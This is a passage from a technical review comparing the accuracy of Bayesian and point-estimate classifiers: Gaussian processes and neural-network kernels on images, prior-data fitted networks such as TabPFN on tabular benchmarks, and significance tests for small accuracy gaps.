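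The GPs in the table treat classification as regression. They code the labels as numbers and predict, for each class,

$$\mu_* = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\, t,$$

where $k_*$ holds the kernel values between the new image and the training images, $K$ those among the training images, $t$ the coded labels and $\sigma^2$ the noise variance. The class with the largest $\mu_*$ wins. Since the posterior is Gaussian, its mean is also its peak, and its variance is the same for every class. The MAP estimate with the same kernel would therefore give exactly the same labels. Averaging over functions costs these GPs no accuracy at all, so any loss must come from the kernel or from the regression likelihood.

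Without pooling, the GP's kernel also loses the effect of sharing filters across positions, which convolutional networks rely on. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a shifted object produces the same features in a shifted position. Sharing filters affects only the covariance between features at different positions, but the kernel without pooling depends only on how the features of two images covary at matching positions. Novak and colleagues prove that this GP is identical to that of a network with separate filters at each position. Pooling restores the missing covariances, and the GP's error falls by 10 points.

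Novak and colleagues suggest that SGD may have an advantage over fully Bayesian training, but they tested no finite-width Bayesian networks. In the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo experiments, a finite convolutional network scored about 6 points higher with Bayesian averaging than with SGD. The two studies used different architectures, but infinite width, which freezes the features, seems a more probable cause of the Gaussian processes' lower accuracy than Bayes' rule.

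*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to a matched test, comparing two kernels for the same infinitely wide architectures. The neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel describes the Bayesian network, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes the network after gradient descent with small steps. The NNGP kernel was usually more accurate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FashionMNIST, provided that regularisation was carefully tuned for each kernel. It also needed about half the memory and computation. At infinite width, then, the Bayesian treatment seems to improve accuracy slightly.

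They also found why fully connected GPs were more accurate than the corresponding networks. A trained network keeps some randomness from its initial weights, which adds to its error. Averaging several networks removes much of this randomness, and ensembles of fully connected networks were about as accurate as the kernels. With convolution and pooling, ensembles were significantly more accurate than the best kernels, so those networks must have learned something that the kernels lacked.

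Better preprocessing and more computation have since narrowed the gap. In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora (2019) reported a convolutional NTK 6 points behind its finite network, with batch normalisation and similar aids switched off. Lee and colleagues later whitened the images to reduce correlations between neighbouring pixels, which brought the pooled kernels to within 1 or 2 points of a plain finite network trained with a small learning rate and no weight decay.

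*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest kernel experiments. A standard kernel, which compares images by the distance between their pixels, has an error of around 40% on CIFAR-10 and takes less than one GPU minute to compute. A kernel derived from a good convolutional network takes around 300 GPU hours but has an error of about 10%, so changing the kernel alone lowers the error by about 30 points. Adlam and colleagues then used augmentation to expand the training set twentyfold and reached 91.2% accuracy, which they describe as the best result for a pure kernel method. The augmented SGD network that Wenzel and colleagues used as a baseline was only one point more accurate, though it was small by 2023 standards.

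### The price of exact inference

Computing $\mu_*$ means solving a system of equations with an $n \times n$ matrix, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Memory grows with $n^2$, and the time standard solvers take grows with $n^3$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and a direct solution takes on the order of $10^{14}$ operations. A proper classification likelihood requires even more computation, because the usual approximations to the posterior repeatedly factorise a matrix of this size.

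Adlam and colleagues used an iterative solver to avoid the cubic scaling, but they still had to compute and store the kernel matrix, which took up about 100 terabytes for five million images. Numerical precision is another problem. Lee and colleagues found that with pooled kernels, 32-bit arithmetic starts to hurt performance at around 10,000 examples, because rounding errors become larger than the matrix's smallest eigenvalues.

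Most practical GP classifiers use a sparse approximation instead. It summarises the function by its values at $M$ inducing points, which may be training images or artificial ones that the method learns. In effect it replaces the kernel matrix with

$$Q = K_{nM}\,K_{MM}^{-1}\,K_{Mn},$$

where $K_{nM}$ holds the kernel values between training examples and inducing points. The cost falls to roughly $M^2 n + M^3$. With 1,000 inducing points on CIFAR-10, that is about 2,500 times cheaper than the exact calculation.

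Using inducing points can reduce accuracy, because the prediction for a new image depends only on its similarity to those points. If two images have different labels but resemble every inducing point equally, the classifier makes the same prediction for both. Adlam and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on 1.6 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. The error kept falling as they raised the rank of their approximations (which corresponds to $M$) to 50,000, but it remained well above that of the full kernel.

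Shi, Khan and Zhu (2019), in *Scalable Training of Inference Networks for Gaussian-Process Models*, list similar results for convolutional kernels on MNIST. Exact regression had an error of 0.96%, while a sparse approximation with 1,000 training images as fixed inducing points had an error of 2.4%. When they tried to learn better inducing points for a convolutional kernel, training became unstable, which they attribute to the difficulty of searching a space with so many dimensions.

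Their own method, GPNet, uses a neural network to approximate the GP posterior, with a softmax likelihood in place of regression. Its error was 1.12% on MNIST and 24.63% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 error is 8 percentage points lower than that of Novak and colleagues' exact GP without pooling, although the two GPs have different kernels and likelihoods, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, when an approximation does so much better than exact inference, some of the improvement may come from the approximating network, which can learn features, unlike the GP it is supposed to imitate.

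### Gaussian processes built for images

A separate line of work tried to build a better kernel without borrowing one from a neural network. Its main results on CIFAR-10 are:

| Model | Layers | Inducing points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard kernel on whole images | 1 | 200 | 55.05% |
| Convolutional GP | 1 | 1,000 | 64.6% |
| Deep convolutional GP | 2 | 384 per layer | 73.85% |
| Deep convolutional GP | 3 | 384 per layer | 75.89% |
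| SOLVE-GP | 3 | 768, 768 and 2,000 | 80.30% |

The convolutional GP, which van der Wilk and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares small patches instead of whole images. It puts a GP prior on a function $g$ of a single patch and adds up the responses,

$$f(x) = \sum_{p} w_p\, g\bigl(x^{[p]}\bigr),$$

where $x^{[p]}$ is the $p$-th patch of the image and $w_p$ its weight. Two pictures can now count as similar because they contain similar details in different places. But the model only adds up evidence from separate patches, so it can't learn that a wheel below a window means something different from either alone.

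Blomqvist and colleagues addressed this by stacking layers. The responses of several patch functions form a new image, and the next layer takes patches of that image as input. With one layer and 384 inducing points, their model reached 58.65%. A second layer added 15 points, and a third added only 2. Kumar, Singh and colleagues had already combined deep GPs with convolutional kernels in *Deep Gaussian Processes with Convolutional Kernels* (2018). They reported better results than earlier single-layer GPs, although Blomqvist and colleagues did not consider the improvement over the convolutional GP significant.

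The next gain came from better inference. The inducing points in these models are themselves patches and act much like the filters in a convolutional network, so having too few limits which patterns the model can detect. Doubling their number normally multiplies the computation in the main matrix operation by eight. In *Sparse Orthogonal Variational Inference for Gaussian Processes*, Shi, Titsias and Mnih (2020) introduced SOLVE-GP, which only doubles that computation. It splits the function into a part determined by the first set of inducing points and an independent remainder, which has its own set.

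In their three-layer model, this raised accuracy from 78.76% to 80.30%. The ordinary approximation with the same total number of inducing points scored 80.33%, but each training step took two-thirds longer. The smaller sparse approximation had therefore lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points, with the kernel and the prior unchanged. Shi, Titsias and Mnih believed theirs was the first model made purely of GPs to pass 80% on CIFAR-10. They used no augmentation, so the SGD network of Izmailov and colleagues, which reached 83.44% without it, is a reasonable comparison. The best network with pooling in Novak and colleagues' table reached 85.15%.

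Researchers still work on kernels for raw pixels, though they sometimes test them on much easier images. *Structured Relevance Determination and Channel Additive Gaussian Processes for Image Data* (2026) tests sparse GPs on MNIST and gives each patch of pixels its own length scale. Patches of 4×4 and 7×7 pixels reduced the classification error. Even a fully connected GP classifies nearly 99% of MNIST correctly, so success on MNIST is weak evidence that a kernel will work on photographs.

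### Gaussian processes on learned features

The simplest way to give a GP good features is to take them from a neural network. In deep kernel learning, a network turns each image into a short list of numbers, a GP classifies those numbers, and gradient descent trains both together. An early version scored 77.0% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the deep convolutional GP of Blomqvist and colleagues.

Tran, Bonilla and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes*, replaced the fully connected layers at the end of a convolutional network with a GP. They reached about 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100 without augmentation, well above earlier hybrids of the two. But they concluded that adding a GP does not significantly improve on a standard convolutional network, and their results support the view that the convolutional layers account for most of the accuracy.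 The earlier hybrids were also poorly calibrated, with some overconfident and one underconfident.

By 2026, accuracy depended mainly on which network supplied the features. *SIKA-GP* (2026) combines GP layers with a ResNet-18 and reports 94.78% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than two other kinds of GP layer on the same architecture. *Generalized Matheron Variational Implicit Processes* (2026) compares eight methods on frozen features from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. Its own method, a relative of the GP with a more flexible prior over functions, did best at 94.45%. *Onsager-Machlup Posterior Transport for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2026) reports 88.6% to 88.8% for four versions of a two-layer GP on frozen features from a ResNet-50. These results are about 6 points below the other two papers' best, a much larger gap than the 0.2 points among the four versions.

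A GP on top of a network doesn't guarantee sensible probabilities either. The method using CLIP features had an NLL of 0.167, in an experiment that set aside 5,000 images for recalibration. The best of the four ResNet-50 versions had an NLL of 1.64 on CIFAR-10 and 7.01 on CIFAR-100. Giving all 100 classes equal probability would produce an NLL of 4.61, so this GP's probabilities on CIFAR-100 were worse than uniform ones by this measure, even though it chose the right class about two-thirds of the time.

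*Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations* (2026) compares simple classifiers trained on frozen features with few labelled images, which shows how much a kernel can add once the features are good. With the larger number of labels on CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 79.6%, and two kernel methods whose predictions have the same form as GP regression reached 80.5% and 80.7%. The standard deviations were around 0.4 points, so the gain from the kernel is real but small.

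*Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) replaces the activation functions of a frozen network with GPs whose means equal the original activations. The GPs supply only the uncertainty, and the network's point predictions stay exactly the same. For methods like this, accuracy is unchanged by design, as it is for a two-class Laplace approximation.

### Four classifiers with the same kernel

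Comparing GPs with other kernel methods removes the question of features, because every method can use the same kernel. The GP classifier has three well-known relatives. For two classes, all four methods can base their decision on a score of the form

$$f(x_*) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, k(x_i, x_*),$$

possibly plus a constant. Training chooses the coefficients $a_i$.

- Kernel ridge regression codes the labels as numbers and minimises squared error plus a penalty. Its prediction is the same as the GP regression mean $\mu_*$, with the penalty in the role of $\sigma^2$.
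- A support vector machine uses a loss that is zero for every example far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Many coefficients are then exactly zero, and the score has no direct meaning as a probability.
- A relevance vector machine is Bayesian, but it gives each coefficient its own prior variance and learns these variances from the data. Most of them shrink to zero, which leaves a very short sum.
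- A GP classifier uses a likelihood meant for class labels and averages over the posterior.

In a two-class problem, a GP classifier with a Laplace approximation gives the same labels as its MAP estimate. If it is less accurate than a support vector machine with the same kernel, the cause must therefore be the loss function or how the settings were chosen, not averaging over the posterior. A GP kernel's length scale is usually set by maximising the marginal likelihood. Settings for support vector machines and kernel ridge regression are usually chosen by cross-validation, which can select directly for a low error rate.

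Comparing kernel ridge regression with GP regression most cleanly isolates the effect of uncertainty estimates on accuracy. With the same kernel and the same $\sigma^2$, the two methods are the same classifier, except that GP regression also gives error bars. Their accuracy can differ only because of different settings or approximations.

Milios, Camoriano and colleagues (2018), in *Dirichlet-based Gaussian Processes for Large-scale Calibrated Classification*, asked how much a GP loses when it treats labels as numbers. Ordinary label regression assumes the same Gaussian noise everywhere, which is a poor description of a class label. They proposed transforming the labels first. Each training example contributes one count to its own class, plus a small constant $\alpha_\epsilon$ to every class. A class with count $\alpha$ then gets the regression target and noise variance

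$$\tilde y = \log \alpha - \tfrac{1}{2}\tilde\sigma^2, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = \log\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 1\right).$$

With $\alpha_\epsilon = 0.01$, the true class gets a target of −0.33 with variance 0.69, and every other class gets −6.9 with variance 4.6. The model therefore fits the true class's target closely and can deviate much further from the others. Exact GP regression on these targets, followed by a softmax, gives class probabilities without the repeated matrix factorisations of GP classification.

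Milios and colleagues compared GP regression on transformed labels with variational GP classification, plain GP regression and kernel ridge regression on nine datasets, which had between 10,980 and 4 million training examples. All four methods used the same type of kernel and sparse approximations. GP classification beat plain GP regression in most cases. The transformed labels usually gave results between those two, and sometimes beat both GP classification and kernel ridge regression. Milios and colleagues describe the method's accuracy as essentially the same as that of GP classification.

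The difference in training time was far larger. On a dataset of distorted printed letters, GP classification took about 14,000 seconds and the new method took 201 seconds with the same number of inducing points. On two other datasets, the new method was about 12 and 60 times faster. When Milios and colleagues used some of the saved time for more inducing points, its error fell below that of GP classification on all three datasets. So for a fixed amount of computing time, the cruder likelihood with a finer sparse approximation can be more accurate.

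Plain regression harmed calibration much more than accuracy. Its ECE on the letters was 0.35, compared with 0.037 for GP classification and 0.054 for the transformed labels. The smaller effect on accuracy suggests that the regression likelihood in Novak and colleagues' experiments explains only a small part of the 8-point gaps on CIFAR-10, although none of the nine datasets contained photographs.

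*Scalable Gaussian process inference via neural feature maps* (2026) has since applied the transformed labels to images again, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It learns features with a standard convolutional network instead of using a fixed kernel on pixels, and reports training runs of around 200 seconds.

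## Tabular data and networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction

Gaussian processes were less accurate than convolutional networks on photographs, mainly because their kernels were poorly suited to images. Approximate Bayesian prediction does much better on tabular data, such as patient records or loan applications. For about twenty years, the strongest classifiers for tabular data were gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it. Neural networks trained to imitate Bayesian prediction now lead the standard benchmarks, ahead of carefully tuned boosted trees. Approximating a Bayesian average therefore need not reduce accuracy, though it is less clear how much of the networks' lead comes from the averaging.

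### Learning from simulated datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced the prior-data fitted network (PFN). It is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, but its input is a whole dataset. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a data-generating process at random from a prior. It might be a neural network with random weights that turns inputs into labels.
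2. Generate a dataset from that process and hide some of the labels.
3. Give the transformer the labelled examples $D$ and an unlabelled input $x$, and read off its class probabilities $q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$.
4. Adjust the transformer's weights $\theta$ to reduce minus the log of the probability it gave to the hidden label.

After pretraining, the weights stay fixed. The user gives the transformer the labelled rows of a real table together with the new rows, and it returns class probabilities for the new rows in a single pass.

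A coin example shows why this approximates the posterior predictive. Suppose half the simulated coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%, and the transformer receives one toss, a head. Among simulated datasets that start with a head, 90% come from the first kind of coin, so the next toss is heads in $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 82\%$ of them. Answering 0.82 gives an average loss of 0.47, the lowest possible, while picking the likelier coin and answering 0.9 gives 0.50. The transformer therefore learns to answer 0.82, the posterior predictive probability of heads, without anyone computing a posterior.

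In general, the training loss is the expected NLL over everything the prior can generate. For a given $D$ and $x$, the hidden labels follow the posterior predictive $p(y \mid x, D)$, so the loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{D,x}\Bigl[H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\bigr) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, D)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot \mid x, D)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

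The entropy $H$ does not depend on the transformer, so reducing the loss reduces the KL divergence and brings the transformer's output closer to the posterior predictive. The divergence is zero only when the two are equal. The method needs only a way to simulate data from the prior, so the prior can be far more complicated than a sampler or a variational method could handle.

Müller and colleagues first tested PFNs on Gaussian processes with a known exact answer, and found the predictions almost indistinguishable from it. They then used small real tables, each with 30 labelled rows and two equally common classes. They compared methods by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. A PFN with a prior over neural networks had the best mean rank of eight methods, 2.8, compared with 3.4 for XGBoost, a popular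 version of boosted trees. Its ECE was also lower, at 0.025 compared with XGBoost's 0.066. The PFN took 13 seconds for all the datasets, while XGBoost took about 20 hours, presumably mostly to search for good settings.

### TabPFN

*TabPFN* (2022) turned the idea into a classifier for tables of up to 1,000 rows. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much stronger version. Its prior generates each dataset from a random causal graph. Random noise enters at the graph's starting nodes and passes along the edges, where small neural networks, decision trees and other random functions transform it. The values at some nodes become the table's columns, and the values at another become the label. The simulator also adds common problems, such as missing values and irrelevant columns. Pretraining took two weeks on eight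 consumer graphics cards and used about 130 million simulated datasets.

Hollmann and colleagues tested it on 29 real classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, 500 columns and 10 classes. They rescaled AUC on each dataset so that the best method scored 1 and the worst 0:

| Method | Normalised AUC |
|---|---|
| TabPFN, default settings | 0.939 |
| TabPFN, tuned | 0.952 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees), default settings | 0.752 |
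| CatBoost, tuned for up to 4 hours | 0.822 |
| AutoGluon, a tuned mixture of many models | 0.914 |

The default TabPFN took 2.8 seconds per dataset on average, not counting pretraining. The rescaling makes the differences look larger. If the methods' AUCs on a dataset ranged from 0.90 to 0.92, the gap of 0.187 between the two default settings would be less than 0.004 in actual AUC.

### Standings on TabArena

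Most developers now compare their models on TabArena, which Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TabArena*. It has 51 datasets with between 500 and 100,000 training rows, and ranks methods by Elo, a rating borrowed from chess. A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN-3.5*, report these results from September 2026:

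| Method | Elo | Fitting time per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1866 | 1.8 s |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast, four passes | 1780 | 0.8 s |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast, one pass | 1703 | 0.3 s |
| TabPFN-3 | 1631 | 1.3 s |
| TabICLv2 | 1565 | 0.7 s |
| RealMLP (ordinary network), tuned and ensembled | 1474 | 2,951 s |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1404 | 417 s |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1394 | 1,346 s |
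| XGBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1352 | 693 s |

TabICLv2 is another PFN, from a different research group. When the 13 regression datasets are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 still leads LightGBM by 434 points on the remaining 38 classification datasets, so it should do better than LightGBM in about 92% of comparisons.

A method can win often but only by small margins. Jäger and colleagues also report how much each method's error would fall, on average, if its user switched to the best method for each dataset. For classification, this reduction is 8.9% for TabPFN-3.5 and 18.8% for LightGBM. If the best AUC on a dataset is 0.92, these percentages correspond to AUCs of about 0.912 for TabPFN-3.5 and 0.901 for LightGBM, so TabPFN-3.5's typical lead might be around 0.01.

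None of these scores is accuracy. According to *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026), TabArena uses AUC for its 30 two-class datasets and NLL for the eight with more classes. AUC depends only on how a classifier ranks the examples, so better calibration alone could not have produced the lead on the two-class datasets. The NLL results are less secure, because recalibration would probably have improved most of the rivals' scores. The best evidence on accuracy comes from TabBench V2, a benchmark of 189 classification tasks with up to 150,000 rows. *When trees still beat tabular foundation models* reports that the latest pretrained models win about 83% of the time on accuracy in that benchmark. This suggests that the accuracy cost is negative, but a win rate does not show its size.

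Prior Labs, TabPFN's developer, produced the figures in the table, and some of its staff help to maintain TabArena. The order of the top models is also unsettled. Two days after the TabPFN-3.5 report, a Chinese news article, *稳准智能联合清华发布Limix-2* (凤凰网, 2026), gave a TabArena Elo of 1935 for a rival, LimiX-2. In November, *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) announced that Amazon's model led all single models on the benchmark. *Tabular Models Benchmark* (Kalelioğlu) compared 13 models on 19 other datasets and ranked LimiX-2 first, TabPFN-3.5 third and Mitra-v2 seventh. But every pretrained model finished above every version of boosted trees, so the pretrained models' lead over trees looks much firmer than their order.

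### How much comes from averaging

A sceptic could argue that this lead comes mostly from a well-designed prior, extensive pretraining or combining several passes, and that averaging over models contributes little.

Averaging over passes explains only a small part of TabPFN-3.5-Fast's lead over LightGBM. By default, the model averages four passes over reordered copies of the table, which adds 77 Elo points to a single pass's score. A single pass still scores 299 points higher than LightGBM, whose own score already benefits from ensembling.

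The prior and the pretraining matter much more. TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 both approximate a posterior predictive, yet they are 235 points apart, slightly more than the 227 points between TabPFN-3 and LightGBM. Jäger and colleagues attribute the improvement to a wider network, better encoding of the table's cells, joint training on classification and regression, and a revised prior. The prior also mattered in Müller and colleagues' first test on real tables, where replacing the prior over neural networks with one over Gaussian processes worsened the PFN's mean rank from 2.8 to 3.8. According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), the simulator that defines TabICL's prior uses functions fitted by XGBoost, a competing tree-based method, so the network learns to handle the kinds of patterns that trees find easily.

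However, a good prior is part of a Bayesian method, so crediting the prior does not rule out a benefit from averaging. Separating the effects of the prior and averaging requires a point-estimate classifier that uses the same prior but predicts from only the single most plausible data-generating process. Müller and colleagues came closest in a regression experiment with Gaussian processes whose kernel settings were unknown. They compared a method that used only the most plausible settings with a PFN that averaged over possible settings. The PFN had the lower NLL on data drawn from the prior that both methods used. We would expect this result from the optimality argument when the prior is correct, so it does not show how much averaging helps on real tables.

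*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether PFNs compute something close to the Bayesian average. The PFN was a large TabICL network trained on a prior simple enough for conventional sampling. TabICL's own simulator generated the columns, and a random neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units generated the labels. For each dataset, 24 Markov chains served as a reference. The chains had a slightly lower NLL than the PFN, so more exact averaging would have improved the predictions slightly. The two were close at every dataset size, and the gap depended mostly on how common similar datasets had been in pretraining. The full priors behind TabPFN and TabICL are too complicated to sample from in this way, so the same check can't be run on them.

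For those priors, Hülskamp and colleagues measured how often separately pretrained networks disagree. Two perfect imitations of the same posterior predictive would always agree on data that the prior covers. On TabArena, pairs of small TabICLv2 networks chose different classes for 5.9% to 7.5% of the test rows, depending on their size. More pretraining data reduced the disagreement only slowly. Disagreement this large could easily produce differences of one or two points in accuracy that are unrelated to the Bayesian ideal.

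Averaging these networks gives a matched comparison because the members share a design and a prior and differ only in their random starts and simulated data. Ensembles of four or eight beat their average member on accuracy, AUC and NLL at every model size and table size tested. With 1,000 labelled rows, the log predictive density (minus the NLL) improved by 1.7% to 3.1%. Methods that explore the region around one solution added less, with IVON adding 0.2% to 2.5% and a stochastic-gradient sampler that started from the ensemble's members adding at most 0.42%. As with image classifiers, a larger network is an alternative, because an ensemble of networks of one size performed about as well as a single network of the next size up.

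This second kind of averaging is over the transformer's weights, whereas a single PFN pass already approximates an average over data-generating processes. Whether the single network is Bayesian is partly a matter of definition. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, note that one can interpret a PFN without Bayes, as a pre-tuned predictor. They also point out that it gives only a point estimate of each class probability. A PFN might estimate a patient's chance of recovery at 70%, but its output does not show whether more data would probably change that number.

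### Large tables, many classes and unfamiliar groups

TabArena splits its datasets into training and test rows at random, which suits PFNs because their simulated datasets are usually split the same way. *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026) assembled 142 datasets, including harder cases where all the test rows come from a later period or from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The comparison included three pretrained models that predate TabPFN-3.5 and eight conventional ones, with 25 random configurations for tuning.

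The best pretrained model was significantly better than every conventional method on half of the datasets and matched the best of them on another 20%. On the remaining 42 datasets, conventional methods were clearly better. When Purucker and colleagues analysed several properties of the datasets together, only two significantly affected the pretrained models' rank: having more than 100,000 training rows, and having test rows from unfamiliar groups. The models' apparent weakness when tested on later periods was mostly due to the size of those datasets. Part of the deficit on large tables was artificial, because two of the three pretrained models did not run on them and received the score of a default random forest. But TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, which did run, also fell far behind.

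Hülskamp and colleagues' analysis of errors helps explain the problem with new groups. Even an exact Bayesian average makes errors when it has few labelled rows, and a PFN adds some error by imitating the average imperfectly. A third source of error is a mismatch between the simulated tasks and the real ones, which longer pretraining or more faithful averaging may not fix. If the simulator never produces test rows from a new group, the posterior predictive is optimal for the simulated tasks but not necessarily for real tasks with new groups.

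In response, TabPFN-3.5 was trained with such groups added to the simulator. It now ranks first overall on the harder benchmark, and on tables of up to 100,000 rows it matches the best conventional methods for unfamiliar groups and later periods. In some datasets, however, TabPFN was given the column that identifies the group, which the benchmark's standard procedure removes. When larger tables are included, tuned ordinary networks still do best for both unfamiliar groups and later periods.

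The 2025 version of TabPFN could natively predict at most ten classes, because its simulated training data never had more, and Google's TabFM still has this limit. TabPFN-3.5 accepts more classes and up to a million rows, but beyond about 128,000 rows its computing time grows with the square of the number of rows.

Trees can also make predictions faster once trained. With 10,000 labelled rows and 10 columns, the 2025 TabPFN took 0.2 seconds to classify one new row, while CatBoost took 0.0002 seconds. *TabBioMed* (Ioannidis, 2026) compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets and found that pretrained models predicted best as a family, but that trees and tuned ordinary networks often did better when training resources or prediction time were limited.

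## How to read a gap of one or two points

Many of the accuracy gaps between Bayesian and point-estimate classifiers are only one or two percentage points. On a test set of 200 items, one point is two answers and could easily come from chance. On 10,000 items, it is 100 answers, which is less likely to be due to the choice of test items, but retraining the two classifiers might still reverse their order. Significance tests help with both problems, but they can miss a real gap or detect one too small to matter.

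### Two classifiers on the same test items

A test set is a sample of the inputs a classifier could meet, so accuracy on it differs somewhat from accuracy in general. If a classifier gets a share $a$ of $N$ items right, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{a(1-a)/N}$. Suppose a Bayesian classifier gets 95.0% of 10,000 items right and a point-estimate classifier gets 95.5%. Their standard errors are 0.22 and 0.21 points. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.30 points, so

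$$z = \frac{0.5}{0.30} = 1.66.$$

If the true accuracies were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 10% of such experiments. That is above the usual 5% threshold for significance ($z = 1.96$), so the gap is not significant.

The results are not independent, however, because both classifiers answer the same items and tend to fail on the same hard ones. The counts might be:

| | Point estimate right | Point estimate wrong |
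|---|---|---|
| Bayesian right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Bayesian wrong | 250 | 250 |

McNemar's test uses only the 450 items on which one classifier is right and the other wrong. If the classifiers were equally accurate, each of these items would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. The split of 250 to 200 gives

$$z = \frac{250 - 200}{\sqrt{450}} = 2.36,$$

and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The gap is now significant, although neither accuracy has changed. The first calculation in effect assumed 905 disagreements, which is how many two unrelated classifiers with these accuracies would have.

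The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of disagreements as well as the size of the gap. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the SGD network chose different classes for about 1,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the 6.2-point gap between them is 620 images. Even if one network was right and the other wrong on all 1,500, $z$ would be 16, so sampling of the test images can't explain the gap.

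A one-point gap is much weaker evidence on a smaller test set. With 1,000 items and 100 disagreements, it means a split of 55 to 45, and $z$ is only 1.0. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of items and truly differ by one point, a test needs about 7,800 items for an 80% chance of a significant result. Papers usually report accuracies without the number of disagreements, so readers can only do the calculation that treats the two results as independent, which normally understates the evidence for a gap.

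### Repeated training runs

McNemar's test compares two trained networks, but a claim about how much accuracy is lost through Bayesian averaging is about two methods. Retraining a network with a different random seed changes its starting weights and batch order, which usually changes its accuracy a little.

Suppose accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference between single runs of two equally good methods then has a standard deviation of 0.42 points, so a gap of 0.5 points could easily come from variation between runs, even if it is significant under McNemar's test. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to 0.19 points. Extra runs don't remove the error due to the choice of test items, because every run uses the same items.

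Reporting the best of several runs for one method and the average for the other creates a gap even when the two methods are equally accurate. With the same standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of five runs is about 0.35 points above the average.

Researchers with small datasets often use cross-validation instead of a fixed test set. They split the data into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, and let each part serve as the test set in turn. Repeating this ten times with new splits gives 100 accuracy differences, but these are far from independent, since the training sets overlap heavily. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, use a correction that Nadeau and Bengio proposed for this problem:

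$$t = \frac{\bar x}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}},$$

where $\bar x$ is the mean of the $n$ differences, $\hat\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $n_{\text{test}}$ and $n_{\text{train}}$ the sizes of the test and training sets. The ordinary $t$-test leaves out the second term under the root.

In one of their comparisons, two classifiers differed by 1.94 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.58 points over the 100 results. The ordinary formula gives a $t$ of about 12, and the corrected one gives 3.5. The 100 results are about as informative as eight independent ones, and further repetition could not raise that number above nine. The correction is a rule of thumb, because there is no unbiased way to estimate the correlation between the results from the results themselves.

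### Tests over many datasets

A researcher with results on many datasets can test whether one classifier tends to win. The simplest method is the sign test, which counts wins and losses and drops ties. If neither classifier were better, the number of wins would be distributed like the number of heads in fair coin tosses. Eight wins and two losses give a $p$-value of 0.11, so even this record is not significant.

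The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also partly accounts for the size of each win. It ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. For differences of −2, −1, 4 and 5 points, the ranks are 2, 1, 3 and 4, and the positive ones sum to 7. If neither classifier were better, the expected sum would be 5. This result slightly favours the classifier with the bigger wins, whereas the sign test would give a draw at two wins each. The Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically, which researchers rarely check.

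Both tests give every dataset the same weight. A difference measured on ten test items counts as much as one measured on 10,000, although the first is mostly noise.

### A non-significant gap is not equality

A $p$-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two classifiers were equally accurate. It is not the probability that they are equally accurate, and a high value may mean only that the experiment was too small.

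In the example with 1,000 test items, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy cost runs from −1 to 3 points. The gap isn't significant, but the data are compatible with a cost of three points. With 10,000 items and 450 disagreements, the interval runs from 0.1 to 0.9 points. That gap is significant, but the data are also good evidence that the cost is below one point. To show that a Bayesian classifier is as accurate as its rival, an author needs a narrow interval around zero rather than a high $p$-value.

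Benavoli and colleagues treat two classifiers as equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one point, a range they call the region of practical equivalence. They compute the probability that the difference lies below, inside or above this region. They compared five simple classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets. (Several have "Bayes" in their names, but none averages over a posterior.) A corrected $t$-test found no significant difference in 341 of the 540 comparisons. In 74 of these, the Bayesian version of the test gave a probability of equivalence above 95%. It was inconclusive in the other 267.

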